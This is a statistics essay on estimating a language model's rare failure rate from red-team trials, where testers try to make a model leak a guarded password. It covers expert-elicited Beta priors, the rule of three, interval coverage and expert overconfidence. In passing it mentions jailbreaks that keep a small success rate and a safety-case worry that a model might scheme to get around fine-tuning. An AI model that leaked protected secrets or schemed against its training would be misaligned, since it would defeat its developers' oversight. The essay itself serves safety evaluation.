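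Roger Cooke's "classical model" combines experts' judgements without requiring them to agree. The experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the method gives more weight to experts whose stated ranges on those questions were both reliable and narrow. A red team could take its test questions from unpublished results on older models.

If a method produces several distributions, the team needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a second expert, who has broken into similar models before, offers Beta(10,190), with a mean of 5%. The team could average the two experts' distributions with equal weights, or it could average their parameters and use Beta(5.5, 194.5). Both results have a mean of 2.75%, but their shapes are very different.

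| | Averaged distributions | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Probability that the rate is below 1% | 43% | 3% |
| Probability that the rate is above 5% | 23% | 4% |
| Prior strength | 41 | 200 |

Averaging the distributions preserves the experts' disagreement. One expert thinks the rate is probably below 1% and the other thinks it is around 5%, so the result has a hump for each. Averaging the parameters produces a confident belief in rates near 2.75%, which neither expert holds. The strength of 41 in the table is that of the single Beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the averaged distributions. The disagreement therefore removes about four-fifths of the team's apparent prior knowledge, a loss that does not show up when the parameters are averaged. Adding the parameters to get Beta(11,389) is even worse, unless the experts' knowledge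 comes from entirely separate evidence.

### How AI risk assessors question experts now

Some AI risk assessments now use structured elicitation, although the best-documented examples ask about something other than a model's failure rate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure developed at SaferAI, a research organisation, and tested mainly on cyberattacks. They divide an attack into steps and ask experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at each step with an AI model of a given ability. They specify that ability by naming the hardest benchmark task the model can reliably solve. Experts also estimate quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

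The interviews follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi study in which experts estimate alone, discuss the results and then estimate again. For each item, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to each expert's probability estimates. To simulate the whole attack, they pick one expert at random for each run and draw every value from that expert's distributions. This in effect averages the experts' distributions rather than their parameters. It also means that if an expert is pessimistic about everything, that pessimism affects every value in the run.

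One risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also try language models as estimators. They give the models the profiles of five security specialists and average the answers. The trends and reasoning in these estimates closely matched those of one of two human expert groups. In a separate test, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a human reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was attentive, but it is little evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

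The Beta distributions here describe the probability that an attack step succeeds in the real world, and no one updates them with red-team counts. Murray and colleagues mention red-teaming as a possible source of evidence, but they prefer benchmarks because red-team results are expensive, apply to one model and soon go out of date.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead of human experts to estimate the probability that particular doubts about a safety case will turn out to be justified. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Delphi panel consists of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which share 40 assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance gives a probability, receives a summary of the others' answers and answers again. The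 process stops after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers falls below ten percentage points.

In a trial run on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's. The panel then assessed eight doubts about a cybersecurity safety case and rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely to hold up. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the process ten times changed the results by only a few percentage points.

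That stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 50 "experts" are copies of one model with the same training. The final average also gives more weight to instances whose answers vary less between rounds, so an instance that repeated the same wrong answer five times would get extra weight. Cooke's method instead gives more weight to experts who have been right before.

Barrett and colleagues also put Beta intervals around the panel's probabilities. They chose the strength of these intervals, ten imaginary observations, without asking the panel how many observations its opinion should count for. A doubt about a safety case is either valid or not, so the 71% attached to one of them is not a rate that 30 trials could update.

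A red team could still use the IDEA interview to ask about its own 20-message sessions, but it would have to replace the request for a "best guess". Murray and colleagues treat that answer as the mode, the most probable value, which can be useless for a rare failure. Beta(1,199), for example, has a mode of zero, a median of 0.35% and a mean of 0.5%, and an expert could honestly give any of the three as a best guess. The team can get the mean without using that term by asking for the probability that the next session will leak the password.

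## Update the prior and read the result

Suppose the red team runs its 30 sessions against the password-guarding model and sees no leak. The expert's prior was Beta(1,199), so the posterior is Beta(1,229). The estimate hardly changes. The mean falls from 0.50% to 0.43%, and the 95% upper credible bound falls from 1.49% to 1.30%.

Most of the confidence that the failure rate is below 1.3% comes from the expert's prior rather than the 30 trials, though a reader who saw only the final figure might not realize this. Before the test, the expert was already 86% sure that the rate was below 1%, and the clean result raises this to 90%. With a uniform prior, the same result gives an upper bound of 9.2% and only a 27% probability that the rate is below 1%.

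Clean trials change the expert's estimate so little because they barely distinguish one low failure rate from another. Thirty clean trials are 0.86 times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%. For 520 clean prompts and candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur calculates a ratio of 0.77. If both candidate rates shrink in proportion while the number of trials stays the same, the ratio approaches 1, which would mean the trials give no evidence for either rate over the other.

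### Two failures in 30 trials

Two leaks move the estimate further. The posterior is then Beta(3,227), with a mean of 1.3% and an upper bound of 2.7%. With the weights of 87% for the expert and 13% for the red team, the mean works out as

$$0.87 \times 0.5\% + 0.13 \times 6.7\% \approx 0.43\% + 0.87\% = 1.3\%.$$

Despite its small weight, the red team's result supplies two-thirds of the posterior mean, because the observed fraction is 13 times the expert's mean. The posterior mean is three times what it would have been if the team had found no failures, but only a fifth of the observed fraction. The posterior probability that the true rate is 6.7% or higher is about 1 in 50,000. It is this low because of the expert's prior; with a uniform prior, it would be 66%.

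Without an expert prior, the posterior mean is 9.4% under the uniform prior and 8.1% under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5,0.5). Both are above the observed 6.7% because these priors, though meant to add almost nothing, have a mean of 50%. The uniform prior counts as two trials, so its mean gets a weight of 2/32, or 6%, in the posterior mean. The Jeffreys prior counts as one trial, so its mean gets a weight of 3%.

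### The rule of three

There is a shortcut for clean tests. Setting (1−θ)^n, the probability of n clean trials, equal to 5% and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and gave it for more than 30 patients. At 30 trials it is already close, with 10% against an exact value of 9.5%.

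The rule means that at any failure rate above 9.5%, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean that the rate is below 9.5% with 95% probability, because a probability for the rate itself requires a prior. A uniform prior happens to give nearly the same bound, about 3/(n+1). For any prior of the form Beta(1,b), the upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/(n+b), a version that Winkler and colleagues credit to Jovanovic and Levy. The expert's prior adds 199 imaginary clean trials to the 30 real ones, so the bound is about 3/229, or 1.31%.

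### Why default priors disagree about a clean test

Statisticians who lack an expert opinion, or don't want to use one, choose a default prior meant to have little influence, such as the uniform prior. The Jeffreys prior, another default, follows from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether one works with the failure rate or its log-odds. The Haldane prior, Beta(0,0), counts as zero trials, so its posterior mean equals the observed fraction of failures. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(1/3,1/3), which puts the posterior median close to the observed fraction as long as the trials include at least one failure and one non-failure.

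| Prior | Mean after 0 of 30 | Upper bound after 0 of 30 | Mean after 2 of 30 | Upper bound after 2 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, Beta(1,199) | 0.43% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 3.1% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 19% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5,0.5) | 1.6% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 17% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3,1/3) | 1.1% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 17% |
| Haldane, Beta(0,0) | undefined | undefined | 6.7% | 15% |

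After two failures, the default priors give upper bounds between 15% and 19%, and a team could accept any of them. After a test with no failures, the uniform prior's bound is nearly twice the neutral prior's, and the Haldane prior gives no usable bound.

This follows from the posterior density, which is proportional to θ^(a+k−1)(1−θ)^(b+n−k−1). Clean trials affect only the second factor, which suppresses high rates. Near zero, the first factor determines the shape, and when k = 0 its exponent is a−1, which comes entirely from the prior. If a < 1, the density goes to infinity as θ approaches zero, and a smaller a puts more probability near zero. If a = 0, the area under the curve is infinite, so it can't be rescaled into a probability distribution. The first failure adds 1 to the first factor's exponent, so the data then help determine the shape near zero.

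Replacing the zeros in Beta(0,0) with tiny positive values avoids the undefined result but can give absurd ones. Under a Beta(0.01,0.01) prior, a single clean trial makes it 87% probable that the failure rate is below one in a million. That prior counts as only a fiftieth of a trial, so you can't judge how much a prior affects a clean result from its strength alone.

A prior with small strength can also affect the result noticeably when failures are few. For one event in 40 trials, Kerman calculates that the posterior probability that the true rate is above the observed fraction is 37% under the Haldane prior, 51% under the neutral prior, 57% under Jeffreys and 73% under the uniform prior. More trials don't remove the difference if the number of events stays at one, and the uniform figure rises slightly, towards 74%.

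All these priors also give no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean trials can make "never" probable. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, return to an old remedy of reserving some prior probability for exactly zero. If a team gives "never" a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over all rates, 30 clean trials raise "never" to 97%. If the other half follows the expert's Beta(1,199) instead, the same trials raise it only to 54%. The uniform prior leads to the higher figure because most of the rates it covers would have produced a failure within 30 trials.

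A red team should be reluctant to assign any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero when a language model's output is random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that jailbreaks that seem not to work still produce harmful outputs with some small probability, which testers can observe if they sample often enough. A rate of zero is a serious possibility only if something outside the model guarantees it, such as storing the password where the model can't read it.

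### Candid or conservative?

Many analysts prefer default priors and upper bounds because they want to be conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should instead be candid, by putting everything they know into the prior and using the whole posterior rather than a single worst-case figure.

They argue partly that choosing a default prior isn't objective, because well-regarded defaults give such different bounds for the same clean test. They also object that symmetric defaults put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is unrealistic for a rare event. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because 30 clean trials leave almost no probability above 50%. The uniform prior causes a more lasting problem at low rates, because it initially treats a rate between 5% and 6% as just as likely as a rate below 1%. If this is wrong, 30 trials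 are too few to correct it.

Their more original argument is that conservative numbers can backfire when someone uses them in a further calculation. This is what happened with the newborn girl, whose chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the upper bound and 5.3% with the posterior mean. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. If p is the share of babies with the disorder, s the test's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

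$$P(\text{disorder} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Using the observed false-positive rate of zero makes it certain that the girl has the disorder. The rule of three, f = 3/13,000, gives her a 1.8% chance of having it, and the posterior mean, f = 1/14,000, gives 5.3%. A doctor who relied on the rule of three would have been too reassuring. The posterior mean is the right number here because the formula needs the probability that a single healthy baby tests positive.

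*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the related problem that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities, and concludes that comparisons based on the rule of three can become incoherent. Suppose a leak requires three independent safeguards to fail together, and each has passed 30 trials. With uniform priors, multiplying the three 95% upper bounds gives a leak probability of 0.078%, about 26 times the product of the three posterior means. This figure is far more pessimistic than "95%" suggests, since all three rates would exceed their bounds only once in 8,000 cases.

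Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), by contrast, use uniform priors throughout *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper on small tests of language models, so that only the test results determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give a narrower interval. But to get the best interval, the analyst has to know the true prior information, which is usually unavailable or unreliable, and a badly justified prior introduces bias.

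I think both sides are right about the cases they have in mind. The data far outweighed the prior in the newborn's case, but the expert's prior far outweighs the data in the red team's. That makes it much harder for an outsider to check whether the expert is being candid, especially if the expert works for the company that wants to release the model.

 

If the team only compares the failure rate with a limit for release, overstating it wastes time but doesn't make anyone less safe. If the team also uses the rate in another calculation, such as one comparing this model with an older one, overstating it can lead them to keep the worse model. A reasonable compromise is to use the expert posterior for internal decisions and publish the uniform-prior result next to it. A team that wants extra caution can openly set a stricter limit and leave the estimate unchanged.

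### Predicting future failures

A laboratory usually cares less about the rate itself than about what will happen after release. For one more trial, the probability of a failure is the posterior mean. For m more trials of the same kind, the probability of no failure is (1−θ)^m if the rate is θ, and averaging this over a Beta(a′,b′) posterior gives

$$P(\text{no failure in } m) = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^m f(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{B(a',\,b'+m)}{B(a',\,b')}.$$

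When a′ = 1, this simplifies to b′/(b′+m). After 30 clean trials, the expert's probability of no failure in the next 1,000 uses is 229/1,229, or 19%, which leaves an 81% chance of at least one. The uniform prior gives 31/1,031, or 3%, which leaves a 97% chance of at least one. These uses are attack sessions like those in the test, not ordinary conversations.

Lopes (2026), in *Posterior Predictive for Bernoulli Trials with Beta Prior*, derives the probability of every possible count. For j failures in m further trials, it is

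$$P(j \mid \text{data}) = \binom{m}{j}\,\frac{B(a'+j,\;b'+m-j)}{B(a',\,b')}.$$

This is the Beta-Binomial distribution, which gives the method its name. With a uniform prior and m = 1, it reduces to Laplace's rule of succession.

The last row of the table shows the result of taking a shortcut and treating the expert's posterior mean, 0.43%, as the known failure rate.

| After 30 clean trials | Failure in the next trial | At least one in the next 30 | At least one in the next 1,000 |
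|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prior | 0.43% | 12% | 81% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.6% | 29% | 83% |
| Uniform prior | 3.1% | 49% | 97% |
| Rate known to be 0.43% | 0.43% | 12% | 99% |

The shortcut is exact for one trial and nearly exact for 30, but for 1,000 it gives a 1.3% chance of no failures when the correct figure is 19%. The error arises because the true rate may be well below its mean. The expert posterior gives a 20% probability to rates below 0.1%, and at 0.1% the model would get through 1,000 trials without a failure 37% of the time. Rates above the mean can't offset this, because the chance of no failures is only 1.3% at the mean and can't fall much further. For m > 1, (1−θ)^m is a convex function of θ, so its average is higher than its value at the average θ.

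The shortcut also understates how many failures a team might see. Both calculations give an average of 4.3 failures in 1,000 attacks. If the rate were known to be 0.43%, a team could be 95% sure of seeing no more than 8, but including the expert's uncertainty raises that limit to 14.

Comparing only the 81% and 83% chances of at least one failure in 1,000 would miss a large disagreement between the Jeffreys and expert posteriors. In the Jeffreys row, the posterior mean is nearly four times the expert's. The Jeffreys posterior also puts more probability both on rates very close to zero and on rates of several per cent.

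People make a similar mistake with the rule of three when they treat three as an upper limit for the number of failures in a second test, after a large clean test of the same size. Three is the limit for the expected number, and the actual number varies around that. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticise this use of the rule in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. Under a uniform prior, the probability of at least one failure in the second test is about 1/2, and it halves with each additional failure. The chance of more than three is therefore about 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% that a 95% limit allows. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

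All these predictions assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses a different method for deployments with far more queries than any test. It estimates the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, rather than scoring the query as a failure or not, and then studies how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. It extrapolates from a test of 1,000 queries to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. This method uses more information than a count of zero failures, although its forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

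### Which intervals keep their stated coverage?

Many evaluation reports give a two-sided 95% interval instead of an upper bound. The interval's coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate, should be close to 95% but often isn't when samples are small.

The usual textbook interval is the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. When a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies, fails in the same way, because resampling 30 trials with no failures only produces more trials with no failures.

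Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure how often each type of interval contained the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. They repeated the whole exercise five times. The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval stayed close to their stated coverage at every size. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed fraction. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, was wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also simulated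 small evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 results.

The Bayesian interval had an advantage in the main simulation because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rates from other distributions, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide at small sample sizes, but less so as the data increased. None of these tests focused on rates as low as a red team hopes to find.

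Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) examined rates close to zero in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. At a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the textbook interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval from a test with exactly one failure now falls just short of 0.5%, and about 15% of tests have exactly one failure. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval, but they warn that both have narrow dips in coverage near zero.

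One of those dips falls almost exactly on the running example. The table gives each interval's coverage if the true failure rate is 0.5% and the team runs 30 trials.

| 95% interval | Range after 0 of 30 | Tests whose interval contains 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 14% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 14% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 86% |
| Uniform prior | 0.08% to 11.2% | 86% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0% to 8.0% | 99% |
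| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 11.6% | 99% |

The textbook and bootstrap intervals miss the true rate of 0.5% whenever the test is clean, which happens 86% of the time. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contain 0.5% after a clean test but miss it after a single failure, which lifts their lower limits to 0.59% and 0.79%. Their good average coverage in the simulations therefore doesn't carry over to this rate. The Jeffreys interval does well at 0.5%, but its coverage dips for true rates just above 8% because its upper limit after a clean test is too low. Brown and colleagues suggest raising that limit, from 8.0% to 11.6% for 30 trials.

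If a red team only needs to know how high the failure rate might be, it can report a one-sided upper bound, which avoids the trouble with lower limits. With a uniform prior and 30 trials, the 95% upper bound is never below 9.2%, so it is always above a true rate of 0.5%. If the true rate is just above 9.2%, the bound is still higher in about 94% of tests.

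## Why expert priors mislead when trials are few

With 30 trials, the expert's prior makes up 87% of the weight in the posterior mean, so the result depends mostly on the expert's two answers. The stated 95% confidence matters as much as the 0.5% estimate. Someone who makes many statements like "I'm 95% sure the rate is below 1.5%" should be right about 19 times in 20. Researchers have tested such statements since the 1960s, and people are usually right much less often.

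### Ranges that are too narrow

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), first circulated as a draft in 1969, reports one of the best-known tests of how well untrained people state distributions for unknown quantities. The subjects were students in Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each quantity, such as the share of students who prefer bourbon to Scotch, a student gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values.

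If people's probability distributions were well calibrated, half of the true values would lie between the quartiles, and only 2% would lie outside the 1st and 99th percentiles. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports results for two groups that together produced 1,670 distributions. Only 33% of the true values lay between the quartiles, and 39% lay outside the 1st and 99th percentiles.

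The wording of the question made little difference to how often students' ranges missed the true value. Alpert and Raiffa asked some students for the 1st and 99th percentiles, and 46% of the true values fell outside. They asked others for a range that should miss only 0.2% of the time, and it missed 40% of the time. Students who gave "minimum" and "maximum" possible values missed 47%. People seem to have one idea of an extreme value and give it whatever probability the interviewer mentions. If the red team's expert would give 1.5% as the upper limit on the failure rate whether asked to be 95% or 99% sure, the fitted Beta(1,b) prior would have a strength of 200 with the first wording and 306 with the second, even though the expert's knowledge is the same.

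Raiffa later told Fienberg that experts were also "surprised a surprising number of times" and that he and his colleagues had to warn them about it.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) provides better evidence on specialists. It pools 49 studies in which 516 experts answered questions from their own fields, including volcanoes, airport safety and infectious disease. Each expert gave percentiles for a set of quantities, usually ten or more, whose true values the organisers knew or would soon learn. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the true values fell between the percentiles about as often as they should. A perfectly calibrated expert would fail this test 5% of the time, but 383 of the 516 experts (74%) failed. Most studies still included one or two experts who passed.

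Weather forecasters are the usual exception. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature. The ranges should have missed 25% of the time and actually missed 27% and 21%. In a third experiment, 51% of 55 temperatures fell within the middle 50% range. But another weather study asked 28 participants about temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall, and they did as badly as the business students. Only 27% of the true values fell within their middle 50% range. Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the good results came from training, experience, the instructions or the quantity being forecast.

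Evidence is mixed on whether regular feedback, like the daily answers forecasters get, is enough to correct overconfidence. After Alpert and Raiffa showed the two groups their results and urged them to spread their extreme values, the share of true values beyond the extremes fell from 39% to 23%, a large improvement but still far above the 2% those ranges implied. One film expert predicted attendance at two local cinemas 175 times over more than a year, learning the actual figures throughout, and improved only in the first few days. In a study by Brown, people got the full history of each quantity before they answered, and 42% of the true values still fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, the range from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the true value.

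Schaefer and Borcherding asked 22 students to express what they knew about a proportion as the size and number of successes of an imaginary sample, which is almost the same as asking for a and b in a Beta prior. On the first day, half of the true values fell outside the implied 98% ranges. After four sessions with detailed feedback, only 6% did, which was better than the same students achieved by giving percentiles. So people can learn to state a prior strength, but a red team that asks for one without training will probably get one that is much too high.

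People who know about overconfidence can still be poorly calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 500 two-choice questions to eight people who knew the research well, themselves included. The eight had an average confidence of 68% and got 75% right, while untrained people had an average confidence of 74% and got 68% right. The best-calibrated group had earlier practised with personal feedback. All three groups were more overconfident, or at least less underconfident, on hard questions than on easy ones, and estimating a new model's failure rate under a new attack is presumably hard.

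### The effect on prior strength

Suppose we should be only 75% or 50% confident when the expert is "95% sure". For the table, we keep a = 1, so each prior is still highest at zero, and lower b until only 75% or 50% of the probability lies below 1.5%.

| Real confidence that the rate is below 1.5% | Prior | Strength | Prior mean | Mean and upper bound after 0 of 30 | Mean and upper bound after 2 of 30 |
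|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Beta(1,199) | 200 | 0.5% | 0.4%, 1.3% | 1.3%, 2.7% |
| 75% | Beta(1,92) | 93 | 1.1% | 0.8%, 2.4% | 2.4%, 5.1% |
| 50% | Beta(1,46) | 47 | 2.1% | 1.3%, 3.9% | 3.9%, 8.1% |

A team that releases a model only if the upper bound is at most 3% would pass this one after two leaks if it used the expert's prior unchanged, but not if it used either of the other priors. The last prior gives a bound above 3% even after a test with no leaks.

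Any Beta prior with a mean of 0.5% puts at least about 90% of its probability below 1.5%. If an expert's claim that the failure rate is below 1.5% deserves only 75% confidence, the expert's mean of 0.5% is therefore also too low, and correcting the prior raises its mean along with its uncertainty.

Alpert and Raiffa's results with students suggest how realistic these rows are. In their data, 39% of the true values lay outside the students' 98% ranges. If half of those misses were on the high side, about 20% of the true values exceeded a bound that students were 99% sure of. When an untrained person gives a 95% bound, it is therefore reasonable to guess that the true value will fall below it 75% of the time, while 50% is pessimistic. Neither figure comes from people estimating the failure rates of AI models, and the correction for a particular expert could be much larger or smaller.

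The errors also compound, rather than cancel, when someone combines several judgements whose ranges are all too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues raise this concern about a 1970s study of nuclear power safety, which used 5th and 95th percentiles for failure rates at every level of its analysis. A model of a cyberattack that multiplies expert estimates for each step has the same weakness.

### Ranges in the wrong place

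An expert can also be wrong about where the failure rate lies. Overconfidence and a wrongly centred estimate often occur together, but they have different causes. *What Do You Think?*, a paper on using expert opinion to predict survey response, lists one for each. Availability bias, the influence of events that come easily to mind, can push an estimate up or down. Anchoring on a first number can make people draw their ranges too tightly around it. An expert who remembers a recent jailbreak may overstate the failure rate, and one who starts from a test last year that found few failures may understate it.

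The two errors also have different effects on the posterior. If the true rate is θ and the expert's mean is m, the posterior mean will on average be wrong by

$$\frac{N}{N+n}\,(m-\theta),$$

where N is the prior strength and n the number of trials. The strength determines how much of the expert's error survives. If the true rate is 3% and the expert said 0.5%, then with N = 200 and n = 30 the posterior mean is too low by 2.2 percentage points on average. The team would need 200 trials to halve the expert's error and 1,800 to reduce it to a tenth. A prior with the right mean causes no such bias, whatever its strength, although a strength that is too high still makes the upper bound too tight.

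Forecasts about AI systems show how far off the centre of a prior can be. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of a randomised trial came out. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use language models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without the models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

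The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, had a median of 16%. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about who forecasts best because the groups were small. The trial also had few successes, about five among 76 people and four among 77, but four in 77 is enough to rule out a rate anywhere near 27%.

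What the forecasters did next suggests that they had little faith in their first answers. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, they now predicted a 7% success rate. The formula for imaginary results, applied to this reaction to real ones, gives a prior strength of about 7, as if the original 27% had rested on seven observed people. (The figure is rough, because it uses group medians and 12 of the 77 did not answer the second survey. If they expected newer models to help more, the implied strength is even lower.)

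On a closely related subject, experts erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

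Forecasts of general AI progress were too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four measures of progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%.

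None of these forecasts was a prior for a failure rate, and an AI lab's own engineer may know far more about one model than a virologist knows about novices. Still, the forecasts are evidence against a simple fix such as doubling every expert's estimate, because forecasters underestimated the models on written tests and overestimated how much they would help in a real laboratory. A red team can't assume that its expert is too optimistic just because that would be the more dangerous mistake.

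### Experts with a stake in the answer

Sometimes the direction of the error is easier to guess. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

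A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each means about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

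Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 without a loss. Written as Beta priors with a = 1, the two positions update very differently on that record.

| Source of the prior | Prior | Chance of a loss within 25 flights at the prior mean | Posterior mean after one loss in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | Beta(1,99999) | 0.025% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Booster record, at its most favourable | Beta(1,49) | 40% | 1 in 38 |

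The managers never stated a distribution, so the prior strength of 100,000 is an assumption. But anyone who uses a Beta(1,b) prior with a tiny mean makes the same assumption, often without noticing. With this prior, the accident only doubles the managers' estimate and leaves it far too low.

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, their managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The managers and the manufacturer gave the lowest figures and the outsider the highest, which fits the idea that self-interest distorts judgement. But the managers were also further from the hardware, and four estimates can't separate the two explanations. Feynman wrote that management exaggerated the product's reliability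 "to the point of fantasy", but he left the motive open.

The managers also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. Booster seals had eroded on several flights without causing an accident, and officials cited those flights as grounds for flying again. Feynman saw the erosion as a warning, since the designers had never meant the seals to erode. A count of losses would have missed the warning too, because all 24 flights would have been counted as successes. A later NASA analysis supports Feynman. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier dates and found that it had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

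A company that wants to release a model has a similar interest in a low failure rate. Some medical researchers reduce this bias by choosing experts with less at stake. *Assessment of transcultural psychotherapy to treat resistant major depressive disorder*, a trial protocol, describes a prior based on the opinions of 15 clinicians who treat suitable patients but don't specialise in the therapy or publish on it. The researchers added a pessimistic prior that halves the average benefit those clinicians expected. Halving is arbitrary, but readers can compare the results under both priors to see whether the conclusion depends on the clinicians' optimism.

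### Results that count twice

Bayes' theorem requires a prior that does not already include the trial results. Suppose the expert hears about 30 clean sessions before the interview and takes them into account. If the team then adds the same 30 sessions to the parameters of the expert's prior, it counts them twice.

Double counting distorts the estimate most when the expert knew little to begin with. An expert who started with a uniform prior and saw 30 trials without a failure would offer Beta(1,31). Adding the same trials again gives Beta(1,61) and an upper bound of 4.8%, about half the correct 9.2%. If the expert started with the stronger Beta(1,199), double counting lowers the bound only from 1.30% to 1.15%. If the 30 trials had included two failures, double counting would instead raise the mean under this stronger prior from 1.3% to 1.9%. The team can't detect the mistake in either case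 by comparing the prior with the data, since the two will agree better than they should.

Experts can acceptably give priors after a trial has begun if they haven't seen its data. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* reports that five experts on an AIDS-related drug trial gave priors while it was running, using only pre-trial information. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* reports that two of the 34 experts approached declined to give priors because they had already seen the results.

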